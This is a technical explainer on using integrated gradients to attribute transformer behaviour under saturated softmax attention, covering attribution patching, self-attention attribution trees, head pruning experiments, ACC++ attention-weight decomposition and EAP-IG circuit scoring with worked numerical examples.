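# Integrated gradients for saturated attention in transformers

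## Why a single gradient fails on saturated attention, and what integration adds

Integrated gradients (IG) divides a neural network's output among the quantities that produced it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it to score inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what a trained network does by studying its internal parts, also use IG to score the parts of transformers, the architecture of most large language models. A single gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one quantity changes very slightly, takes less compute. But it can mislead badly when a transformer's attention is saturated, meaning that small changes have almost no effect on the output but a large change has a big one.

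### How attention saturates

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. In the design of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, every head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The head then takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key and divides it by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of coordinates in a key. The result is the attention score. A function called the softmax turns all the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ that belong to one query into attention weights,

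$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},$$

which are positive and add up to one. The head's output at that token is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Some papers use "attention score" for the output of the softmax, while *LASER* (Duvvuri and Dhillon, 2024) calls the input a logit and the output a probability. The distinction between input and output matters here because the problem with a single gradient arises in the softmax itself.

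Softmax exponentiates the scores, so if one key's score exceeds the only other key's by 8, its weight is about 2,981 times as large, or 0.99966 of the total. Raising the score by one more moves the weight to 0.99988, which would have little effect on later computation. The softmax has saturated, meaning that its gradient here is close to zero, even though a large enough decrease in the score would change the weight a lot.

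Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot product of each query and key by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to address a related problem. If the coordinates of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. For the 64-dimensional heads of the original model, the standard deviation is 8, and they suspected that products of this size push the softmax into regions with extremely small gradients. Dividing by 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1. But the calculation assumes random vectors. Training can make queries and keys longer and align them, so a trained head can still put nearly all its weight on one token despite the scaling.

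### Patching, and the shortcut that replaces it

Activation patching tests whether an internal part of a model matters for a behaviour by changing that part and observing the output. It uses two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a matched version that differs in the detail that drives the behaviour. *PatchLens* (2026) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts and stores the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes. The researcher then runs the clean prompt again, replacing one activation with its value from the corrupted run. If "Paris" becomes much less likely, that activation carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

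The method goes by several names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis. One can also patch in the opposite direction, as *PatchLens* does when it puts Eiffel Tower activations into the Colosseum run and looks for "Paris". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, work from clean to corrupted, and define the effect of a component $n$ as

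$$I(n)=L\big(\text{clean run with } n \leftarrow n_{\text{corr}}\big)-L\big(\text{clean run}\big),$$

where $L$ is a number that captures the behaviour, for instance the difference in log-probability between the right and the wrong next word.

Often the aim is to find a circuit, which *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, describes as the subnetwork responsible for a specific task. Researchers propose a subset of the model's components and connections as the circuit, then commonly test its faithfulness. They ablate everything outside it, for example by substituting values from the corrupted run, and measure what share of the model's performance on the task survives. A circuit that lacks an important component tends to do badly on this test.

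Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár and colleagues count $2.7\cdot 10^9$ neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Nobody is going to run that model billions of times per prompt. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates every one of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. In the version of Kramár and colleagues the estimate is

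$$\hat I(n)=(n_{\text{corr}}-n_{\text{clean}})\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}.$$

This treats the rest of the network as linear around the clean activation. Where that approximation is fair, it greatly reduces the computation needed. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the method as a filter, ranking all components by the estimate and then patching the top ones to verify them. Ranking a component too high wastes only one run, but a component whose estimate is wrongly near zero ends up at the bottom of a long list, where a researcher is unlikely ever to check it. Saturated attention produces this second kind of error.

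### A head with two keys

The smallest case that shows the failure is a head that chooses between two tokens. Write $g=s_1-s_2$ for the gap between their scores. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{s_1}$ gives

$$a_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}=\sigma(g),$$

the sigmoid function, whose derivative is $\sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))$. Duvvuri and Dhillon carry this one step further. If the two tokens have values $v_1$ and $v_2$ (single numbers, to keep it simple), the derivative of the head's output with respect to the first score is

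$$(v_1-v_2)\,\sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g)).$$

Even if the two values differ greatly, so that it matters a lot which token the head attends to, the second factor can shrink the product to almost zero.

Suppose the gap is 8 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The clean weight is $\sigma(8)=0.99966$ and the corrupted weight is $\sigma(0)=0.5$, so patching the gap changes the weight by about 0.4997. The gradient at the clean gap is $0.99966\times 0.00034=0.000335$. Attribution patching multiplies this gradient by the difference of 8, which gives an estimate of 0.0027 (ignoring signs), too small by a factor of about 186.

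The next table repeats the calculation for other clean gaps, always with a corrupted gap of 0.

| Clean gap | Clean weight | True change in weight | Gradient at the clean gap | Single-gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7311 | 0.2311 | 0.1966 | 0.1966 |
| 2 | 0.8808 | 0.3808 | 0.1050 | 0.2100 |
| 4 | 0.9820 | 0.4820 | 0.0177 | 0.0707 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.4997 | 0.000335 | 0.0027 |

The single-gradient estimate is tolerable for a gap of 1. Beyond a gap of 2, the estimate falls while the true effect keeps rising. This is worse than a uniform underestimate because it ranks heads in the wrong order. A partly saturated head with a gap of 2 would rank far above a fully saturated head with a gap of 8.

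Taking the gradient at the other end also gives a wrong estimate. Nanda's original post, *Attribution Patching*, assumes that the corrupted run is the locally linear one. At a gap of 0, the sigmoid is at its steepest, with a gradient of 0.25, and multiplying by 8 predicts that the weight will change by 2. No weight can change by more than 1, and the actual change here is about 0.5, so the prediction is four times too large. This overestimate is less harmful than the false negative if someone verifies the top of the list afterwards, because that check can catch it.

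Real heads have more than two keys, but little changes. If only one key varies and the others stay fixed, its weight is $\sigma(s_j-c)$ with $c=\ln\sum_{k\neq j}e^{s_k}$, which is the same sigmoid shifted sideways, as Kramár and colleagues also point out. If the query varies, all the scores move together, and one needs the full set of softmax derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_i}=a_j\,(\mathbf 1\{i=j\}-a_i).$$

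Here $\mathbf 1\{i=j\}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same key and 0 otherwise. When one weight is close to 1, the rest must be close to 0, and so all of these derivatives are too. Components that affect the output through this head's queries or keys, including those in earlier layers, therefore get only a small gradient through them.

Some evidence suggests that saturation is common. Duvvuri and Dhillon examined a model with 2.2 billion parameters during training and found about 80% of its attention weights below $10^{-3}$ and about 20% below $10^{-7}$. They were concerned with slow learning, and proposed a changed form of attention to fix it, but the same derivative matters here. The 80% figure is the weaker evidence, since weights spread evenly over a thousand tokens would each be $10^{-3}$ without any saturation. The 20% figure is stronger, because a weight of $10^{-7}$ means that some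 other token's score is far higher. More direct evidence comes from Kramár and colleagues, who found many important queries and keys in a real model that attribution patching had ranked much too low.

### Adding up the gradients along the way

The gradient at a gap of 8 is a correct answer to the wrong question. It gives the rate at which the weight changes there, and the researcher wants to know the total change between 0 and 8. The fundamental theorem of calculus connects the two: the integral of a rate of change over an interval equals the total change over that interval. For the two-key head,

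$$\int_0^8 \sigma(s)\,(1-\sigma(s))\,ds=\sigma(8)-\sigma(0)=0.4997.$$

This is exactly the true effect of the patch. The integral is also the average gradient times the length of the interval, or about $8\times 0.0625 = 0.5$. The gradient at the clean endpoint is 0.000335, which is very unrepresentative of the interval. About 76% of the total comes from between 0 and 2, where the head still splits its attention between the two tokens, and less than 4% comes from between 4 and 8.

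Sundararajan and colleagues define the general method for a function $F$ of many variables. Let $x$ be the actual input and $x'$ a baseline, the reference point from which the path starts. The attribution to the $i$-th variable is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and all the variables change together. For each variable, the formula averages the partial derivative along that line and multiplies it by the variable's total change. With the corrupted activations as $x'$ and the clean ones as $x$, attribution patching is the same expression with the sign reversed and the gradient at $\alpha=1$ in place of the average. The integral can't be solved by hand in a real network, so software approximates it by summing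 gradients at a finite number of points, and the result is no longer exact as it was in the two-key example.

### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG from properties that any attribution method should have, because they found that experiments could not separate a bad method from a badly behaved model. The first property, sensitivity, requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one variable and their outputs differ, that variable gets a non-zero attribution. A plain gradient fails this requirement. Their example is $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, so the gradient at $x=2$ is zero and $x$ gets zero attribution. With a baseline of 0, IG averages a gradient of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, then multiplies by the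 distance of 2 to get an attribution of 1. The gradient fails on saturated attention for the same reason, except that the curve flattens gradually instead of at a corner.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also requires implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs must get equal attributions, however different they are inside. Some older methods, such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid flat regions by replacing gradients with finite differences and passing these back layer by layer. The chain rule does not hold in general for finite differences, so the attributions can depend on how the network is built. The axiom guarantees less in work on circuits, where the variables are activations inside the model, because a second network with the same outputs may have no corresponding activations. It guarantees only that attributions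 do not depend on how the computation downstream of those activations is implemented.

Completeness is the property that practitioners use most. The attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=F(x)-F(x').$$

This is the path version of the fundamental theorem of calculus. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) shows that the original statement assumed too little about $F$, and proves that completeness holds if $F$ is Lipschitz continuous (its steepness has an upper limit) and differentiable almost everywhere on the path. The softmax is smooth, so it causes no difficulty. A problem arises only if the path runs along a corner, as with $\max(x,y)$ on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where the partial derivatives never exist. Completeness also gives IG its sensitivity, though *A Rigorous Study of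 Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) notes that this inference needs a path on which no variable doubles back, as is the case on a straight line.

The 2017 paper also argued that path methods, which integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input, are the only methods that satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and the dummy axiom. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions. The dummy axiom gives zero attribution to any variable that the function ignores. The paper then argued that the straight line is the only path that respects symmetry, meaning that two interchangeable variables with equal values get equal credit. If both arguments were right, anyone who accepted the axioms would have to accept IG.

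Neither step holds as stated. The first relies on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, in which more demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this does not carry over to networks, whose outputs can fall as well as rise, and gave a counterexample with a path that doubles back. They repaired the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no variable may get a negative attribution if the output never falls as variables move from the baseline towards the input. Even the repaired result only restricts the possible methods to averages over paths that never double back. The second step fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when the two variables have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input. Lerma and Lucas built a rule that follows the straight line in those cases and a curve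 in all others. They acknowledge that the rule is artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines for it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied the stronger axioms. Among path methods that never double back, IG is the only one that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance, meaning that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the attributions. They also prove results that single out IG among baseline attribution methods in general, but these need less obvious assumptions. They concede that one of these assumptions, proportionality, looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining a network, and they think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method. These caveats weaken the argument that reasonable axioms leave no choice but IG,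 though they do not affect its completeness or sensitivity.

### What the axioms leave open

Completeness still allows different attributions, as an example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. Their function is $F=\min(x_1,x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Because $x_1$ is the smaller variable along the straight line from baseline to input, IG gives it the whole output of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. The Shapley value, which averages each variable's effect over all the orders in which the variables could be switched from baseline to input, gives each of them one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Yet patching $x_2$ alone from 3 to 0 drops the output from 1 to 0, so IG can satisfy completeness while giving a score of zero to a variable whose corruption wipes out the output.

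When used as a substitute for activation patching, IG exactly matches the patching result if the path changes only one component and holds the rest of the input fixed, because completeness then assigns the whole change in output to that component. But IG saves no computation in this case, since patching the component directly takes one run. It saves computation only when many components change along the same path. Each component's score is then its share of their joint effect, which may differ from the effect of patching it alone.

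The axioms also do not determine the baseline. In the two-key example, a baseline gap of 0 gives an attribution of 0.4997. A gap of −8, where the head attends almost entirely to the other token, gives 0.9993. A gap of 6, where the head is already saturated on the same token as at the input, gives 0.0021. All three attributions satisfy every axiom above and correctly measure the change from their own starting points, so the researcher has to choose the starting point that fits the question.

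### Where the path has to run

The two-key calculation worked because the gap moved from 0 to 8 and the sigmoid took a new value at each point. In a transformer, the query and key vectors determine the score, the softmax turns the score into a weight, and the weight multiplies the value vectors. An integration path can start at any of these steps or beyond them, but it helps with softmax saturation only if the model re-evaluates the softmax along the path.

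Take the same head, with $v_1-v_2=1$ and the head's output as the quantity to explain. If the path changes the token vectors, queries, keys or scores, and the head recomputes its weights at each point, the average gradient includes the steep part of the sigmoid. Moving the score gap from 0 to 8 along such a path gives an attribution of 0.4997. If the path instead shrinks the value vectors towards zero while the weights stay fixed at their clean values, the derivative with respect to the score contains the factor $\sigma(8)(1-\sigma(8))$ at every point, so it never exceeds 0.000335. More steps therefore cannot raise the score's estimated effect above the 0.0027 that a single gradient gave.

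Integrated gradients can also use a path over the attention weight itself, here from 0.5 to 0.99966. The output is linear in the weight, so the method correctly attributes 0.4997 to it. This attribution helps show whether the connection between two tokens matters, but not which query or key was responsible. Propagating it back to the query with the softmax gradient at the clean input reintroduces the factor of 0.000335.

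Likewise, a path over activations in layer 20 does not change the attention weights in layer 10, so it cannot correct for a saturated softmax there. The same problem can occur without warning if an implementation saves time by storing the attention weights from the clean run and reusing them at each step. Two implementations of IG with the same baseline and number of steps can therefore give attributions for the head in this example that differ by a factor of more than 180.

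## Scoring attention connections with self-attention attribution

In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) ran integrated gradients along a path over attention weights. For every head and every pair of tokens, their method estimates how much the model's prediction depends on the first token attending to the second. They did not rely on the attention weights alone to show this. In one head of BERT, a transformer that researchers fine-tune to classify text, the token that separates two sentences had large attention weights but low attribution scores. The highest scores went to connections between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other, which are a more sensible basis for the model's prediction that the sentences contradict each other.

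### From weights to scores

The method handles one layer at a time and treats that layer's attention weights as if they were the input to the model. (The paper often calls these weights "attention scores", although they come after the softmax.) It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and store the layer's weights. Each head $h$ has a matrix $A_h$, in which row $i$ holds the weights that token $i$ gives to all tokens.
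2. Multiply every weight in every head of the layer by 1/20, run the rest of the model, and compute the gradient of the output with respect to each weight.
3. Repeat this with 2/20, 3/20 and so on up to 20/20, where the weights have their actual values.
4. Average the 20 gradients for each weight, and multiply the average by the actual weight.

As a formula, with $A$ for all the layer's matrices together and $m=20$,

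$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)\approx\frac{A_h}{m}\odot\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(\tfrac{k}{m}A\big)}{\partial A_h}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two matrices, and $F$ is the model's output, such as the probability of a label. If $m$ is 1, the formula reduces to the weight times an ordinary gradient.

At the start of the path, no token in the layer attends to anything, and researchers disagree about whether that is a neutral baseline. Because all the heads are scaled together, completeness holds for the whole layer, meaning that the scores of all its heads and token pairs add up approximately to the change in output from switching off all of its attention. One head's scores don't add up to the effect of switching off that head. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (Ouyang, Chen and Epps, 2026) describes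 the method as scaling one head at a time, but the original formula scales them all. Implementing that description would produce different scores in any layer with several heads.

Integrating over the attention weights can correct for flatness anywhere between the scored layer and the output. Suppose the probability of the right label is $\sigma(8a)$, where $a$ is one attention weight with an actual value of 1. This is the same curve as in the two-key head, so the weight times a single gradient again gives 0.0027, and the exact integral gives 0.4997. The 20-step formula gives 0.450, which is slightly too low because it takes the gradient at the end of each interval and so never samples $a = 0$, where the curve is steepest. The correction also works for saturated attention in later layers, because those layers recompute their queries, keys and softmax at every step.

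A gradient method is attractive because there are so many connections to score. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a text of 128 tokens has about 2.4 million connections. Ablating them one by one would take about 2.4 million runs of the model. Hao and colleagues scored a text of this length in about one second on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor.

### Attribution trees

Nobody can read 2.4 million scores, so the next step is to reduce them to a diagram of how information flows from the words to the prediction. Hao and colleagues first add up the scores of the heads in each layer, which leaves one number $a^l_{ij}$ for token $i$ attending to token $j$ in layer $l$. They then look for a tree that collects a lot of attribution with few edges. The quantity to maximise is

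$$\sum_l\sum_{(i,j)\in E^l}a^l_{ij}-\lambda\sum_l|E^l|,$$

where $E^l$ is the set of edges kept in layer $l$ and $\lambda$ is a price per edge. An edge is eligible only if its score exceeds a fraction $\tau$ of the highest score in its layer.

Finding the best tree would mean searching through a vast number of combinations, so the algorithm builds one greedily from the top. $\tau$ is 0.4 in every layer but the last. The root is the token with the highest total score, across all layers, for attending to other tokens. The algorithm then goes down from the second-last layer to the first, adding each eligible edge that leads from a token in the tree to a token outside it, along with the new token. At the end it connects every token in the tree to the classification token, whose final vector BERT uses to make its prediction.

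For a film review that BERT correctly classified as positive, the tree gathers the first half of the sentence at "has" and the second half at "spirit", and joins them at the verb "matched". Across the trees for many texts, the distance between connected tokens grew from layer to layer for single sentences. For pairs of sentences, it was short in the first two layers and in layers 6 to 8, and longer in the top three.

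The trees are easy to read partly because they omit information. A token can join a tree only once, so if it influenced the prediction by two routes, the tree shows only one of them. Heads with opposite effects can cancel out when their scores are added. The threshold is relative to each layer's maximum, so even a layer with almost no influence on the prediction has eligible edges. Choosing the root involves adding scores across layers. Each layer's scores already account for the effect of switching off that layer, so the total can count the same information several times.

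### The pruning experiments

Hao and colleagues tested their scores on four datasets. MNLI is a test of whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and RTE is a smaller test of entailment. SST-2 involves classifying sentences as positive or negative, and MRPC involves judging whether two sentences mean the same. In the first experiment, they removed heads from every layer, choosing them by either attribution or average attention weight. Removing the two heads with the highest attribution in each layer made accuracy fall sharply, while keeping only those two gave an accuracy of nearly 97%. Accuracy changed much less when they ranked heads by average weight.

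The 97% looks too high, since the paper lists accuracies between 65.65% and 92.79% for the unpruned model, depending on the dataset and class. This is probably because the scores in this experiment were for the correct label, so the choice of heads could use the answer. The result still suggests that attribution finds important heads that average weight misses, but it is weak evidence of how well a pruned model would do on new texts.

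The second experiment is closer to real pruning, because it fixes one ranking of the heads in advance from 200 held-out examples. The importance of a head is its highest attribution score in each example, averaged over the examples:

$$I_h=\mathbb E_x\big[\max(\mathrm{Attr}_h(A))\big].$$

Hao and colleagues compared this with two measures from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. One is the drop in accuracy when a head is missing. The other, known as the Taylor method, uses a single gradient. It gives every head a multiplier $\xi_h$ that is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off, and takes the derivative of the loss $\mathcal L$ with respect to that multiplier:

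$$I_h=\mathbb E_x\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\xi_h}\right|=\mathbb E_x\left|\sum_{i,j}A_{h,ij}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{h,ij}}\right|.$$

Michel and colleagues wrote the right-hand side with the head's output in place of its weights. The two versions are equal because the output is the weights times the values, so multiplying either the weights or the output by $\xi_h$ has the same effect.

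Attribution did much better than the accuracy drop. The accuracy drop is a weak baseline, because accuracy on 200 examples changes in steps of half a percentage point, and removing a single head often changes very little. In a translation model, Michel and colleagues found that only 8 of the 96 heads in the encoder's self-attention made a statistically significant difference when removed alone. Attribution was competitive with the Taylor method. The gap between them was clearest on MNLI with 10% of the heads left, or about 14 of 144. Attribution kept an accuracy of about 60% there, and the Taylor method about 40%. MNLI has three labels, so guessing would get about a third right.

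The two measures differ in too many other ways to credit the 20 points to integration. Attribution takes the highest entry in a head's matrix, whereas the Taylor method adds up all the entries. The Taylor method also discards the sign, which attribution keeps, and is computed from a loss rather than a probability. A clean test would compare $m=20$ with $m=1$ while keeping everything else in the attribution measure the same.

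Even taken at face value, the gap is a narrow result. Integration can improve little under milder pruning, since Michel and colleagues removed 40% of BERT's heads on MNLI using a single gradient, with no noticeable loss. Integration could plausibly help more under heavy pruning because the path passes through states in which a layer has lost most of its attention, and a heavily pruned model is in a similar state. Recomputing the scores during pruning would remove the need to rely on this similarity. In *Greedy-Gnorm*, Guo and Sheridan (2026) argue that scores computed once on the full model become outdated as heads are removed. Their method uses single gradients and recomputes them after every removal. With about 20% of BERT's heads left, it had an accuracy of 90.08%, compared with 96.82% before pruning. They compared it only with random pruning and with a ranking by how concentrated each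 head's attention is, so it is unclear whether recomputing single gradients works better than integrating once.

Whole heads can also be scored without gradients. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026) masks each head's output in turn and measures the increase in loss. This is feasible because a model has far fewer heads than connections between tokens.

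Hao and colleagues provide some evidence of a different kind that the model relies on high-scoring patterns. They took the highest-scoring word patterns from 3,000 examples and inserted them into other texts. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence cut accuracy on MNLI's entailment class from 82.87% to 0.80%. However, an inserted word changes many connections at once, so this doesn't test the score of any single connection.

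### Later uses, with and without the integral

*On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) also integrates over attention weights from zero, and uses both the resulting scores and the weights to look for commonsense links between words. Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to wearable-sensor data, where the tokens are events such as a blink or a head movement and the model detects when a person switches tasks. They used a model with a single head and averaged the scores over 165 trained copies. *Insights Into the Inner Workings of Transformer Models for Protein Function Prediction* (2023) applies integrated gradients to the output of the attention block instead, giving a score for each head at each position in a protein.

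Other researchers also multiply attention weights by gradients but do not integrate along a path. *METER* (2026) measures the flow of information between parts of a prompt with the weight times one gradient of the loss. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective*, do nearly the same and call the result an "Integrated Gradient (IG) score", although their formula has no integral. When the model is sure of the right answer, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so a score based on it alone can miss connections that the answer depends on. Memory may be one reason to use a single gradient. Even with this simpler method, Tang and colleagues could score at most 12,000 tokens on eight graphics processors with 92 GB each.

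### Why the head attended where it did

Self-attention attribution integrates gradients along a path over the attention weights, so it never differentiates the softmax of the layer it scores. A high score for a connection therefore does not show which query or key made the head attend there.

The method also can't show when a head helps by not attending to a token. Every score contains the attention weight as a factor, so a connection with a weight near zero normally gets a score near zero. Suppose an earlier component reduces a head's attention to the wrong name in a sentence, so that the head attends to the right one. The connection to the right name gets a high score, but the connection that the earlier component suppressed gets almost none.

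One remedy is to integrate further back in the network, over the token vectors that enter a layer. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) do this for BERT in *LIG*, recomputing the queries, keys and softmax at each step. They explain how far a head's output moves from its baseline value. This takes the gradient through the softmax, but it doesn't separate the two ways a token can affect a head's output, which are attracting attention and supplying the value that the head copies. The results also depend heavily on the baseline for the attention step.

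*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) separates the first role from the second by explaining the attention weight itself. For a given head, query token and key token, its method, ACC++, divides the attention weight among the earlier components that produced it.

### Splitting one attention weight among its causes

An attention score can be divided among earlier components because a token's vector at any layer is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of the earlier attention heads and feedforward blocks. The score is a product of a query side and a key side. If one side stays fixed, the score is linear in the other, so it splits exactly into one part per component. Franco and colleagues split each part further by direction, using the singular vectors of the head's combined query and key matrices. They run the calculation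 once for each side.

Let $c_{ij}$ be what contribution $i$ adds to the score of key $j$, so that $s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}$, and let key 1 be the key whose weight $a_1$ we want to explain. Each contribution $i$ gets a multiplier $w_i$, and all the multipliers rise together from 0 to 1. When they equal $\alpha$, the score of each key $j$ is $\alpha s_j$. At $\alpha=0$, all scores are zero and the head attends equally to the $n$ tokens it can attend to. As $\alpha$ rises to 1, its attention sharpens until it reaches the actual weights.

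Each multiplier changes by 1 in total, so its attribution is just the integral of $\partial a_1/\partial w_i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial w_i}=\sum_j\frac{\partial a_1}{\partial s_j}\,c_{ij}.$$

Substituting the softmax derivative, $a_1(\mathbf 1\{j=1\}-a_j)$, gives the formula that Franco and colleagues use:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1 a_1(\alpha)\Big(c_{i1}-\sum_j a_j(\alpha)\,c_{ij}\Big)d\alpha.$$

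The bracket compares what the contribution adds to key 1 with the average of what it adds to all keys, weighted by their current attention. By completeness, the attributions add up to $a_1-1/n$. The calculation takes little compute because the contributions are known after one forward pass and only the softmax has to be recomputed along the path. Franco and colleagues approximate the integral with 64 steps of the trapezoidal rule, which averages the values at the two ends of each step.

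In the two-key head with a gap of 8, suppose one contribution adds 6 to the score of key 1, another adds 2, and neither affects key 2. The bracket becomes $c_{i1}(1-a_1)$, so each attribution is $c_{i1}$ times 0.0625, the average gradient over gaps from 0 to 8.

Integration assigns 0.375 to the contribution of 6 and 0.125 to the contribution of 2. A single gradient at the actual scores would assign them 0.0020 and 0.0007. The ratio is the same, so with two keys integration corrects the size of the attributions, which matters when comparing different heads, but does not change their order within the head.

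With more keys, the split depends on how each contribution changes the other keys' scores. If a third key also receives the contribution of 6 but not the contribution of 2, the scores are 8 for the target, 6 for the third key and 0 for the remaining key, and the target's weight is 0.881.

| Head | Contribution to the target's score | Single gradient | Integrated gradients | Drop in weight if removed alone |
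|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 6 | 0.0020 | 0.375 | 0.119 |
| Two keys | 2 | 0.0007 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| Three keys, rival also gets the 6 | 6 | 0.0016 | 0.162 | 0.094 |
| Three keys, rival also gets the 6 | 2 | 0.2104 | 0.385 | 0.381 |

The contribution of 2 now gets more than twice as much attribution as the contribution of 6. The 6 lifts the target above the remaining key, but only the 2 separates it from the rival. A single gradient also ranks the contributions correctly here, but it gives the 6 almost no attribution because the remaining key has already lost nearly all its attention at the actual scores.

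A contribution that raises every key's score equally gets zero credit, because the bracket is then zero at every point. A contribution that lowers a competing key's score without changing the target's gets positive credit, so a component that steers a head away from the wrong name is now credited for doing so.

The last column of the table shows that an attribution can differ a lot from the effect of removing a contribution. In the two-key head, removing the 6 lowers the weight by only 0.119, because the remaining gap of 2 still keeps most of the attention on the same key. Franco and colleagues therefore use the attributions only to rank contributions. They remove the top contribution, recompute the weight with the real softmax, and repeat until the weight falls below a threshold, which they set between 1.5 and 2.5 times the weight under uniform attention. At 1.5 times, the threshold for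 the two-key head is 0.75. Removing the 6 leaves a weight of 0.881, so the method removes the 2 as well and counts both as causes.

Repeating this for the heads among those causes, and then for the heads that influence them, yields a circuit for a single prompt. Franco and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, the average circuit had 85 components and 154 connections, compared with 205 and 639 with their older method, which approximated attention by a linear function. As with the pruning results, integration doesn't explain the whole difference, because the new method also defines the candidate contributions more narrowly.

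The circuits show why a head attended where it did. One head in GPT-2 Small finds the right name whether it comes first or second in the sentence, but it relies on different signals in each case. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. However, the tracing stops at feedforward blocks. If one of these wrote the signal that attracted a head's attention, ACC++ identifies the block but not what caused it to write that signal.

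## Scoring circuit edges with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every connection in the model, so unlike ACC++, it does not stop at feedforward blocks. But it uses a single gradient, so it can miss connections that act through saturated attention. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replaced that gradient with the average of the gradients at several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Their method, EAP-IG, takes a few times as much compute as EAP and often finds much more faithful circuits.

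### A transformer as a graph

Each component of a transformer reads the sum of the embeddings and all earlier outputs, so a researcher can corrupt one term of that sum and leave the others clean. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the embeddings, the attention heads, the feedforward blocks and the final logits (the model's scores for every possible next token). An edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output.

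GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in it. The number is so high because each head has separate incoming edges for its queries, keys and values. Heads receive 31,320 of the edges, feedforward blocks 1,014 and the logits 157. The separate edges help in studying attention because corrupting an edge into a head's queries or keys changes only where the head attends, while corrupting an edge into its values changes only what it copies.

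Patching every edge would take 32,491 runs for each pair of prompts. Syed and colleagues avoided this by applying attribution patching to edges. For an edge from a sender $u$ to a receiver $v$, the EAP score is

$$\mathrm{EAP}(u,v)=(z'_u-z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L(s).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of a loss with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt $s$. The loss is usually the task metric with its sign reversed, so a positive score means corrupting the edge should hurt performance. The receiver's input is a sum of the senders' outputs, so the same gradient applies to every edge into that receiver.

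Saturation makes EAP scores too small, but they can also be too large. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with real patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The scores agreed only weakly ($R^2=0.27$), and EAP's estimate of the typical effect was about twice the true size. When they gradually moved some of the edges that EAP estimated worst from clean to corrupted, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the gradient at the clean end overstated the total change. Averaging the gradient between the clean and corrupted values can correct both overestimates and underestimates.

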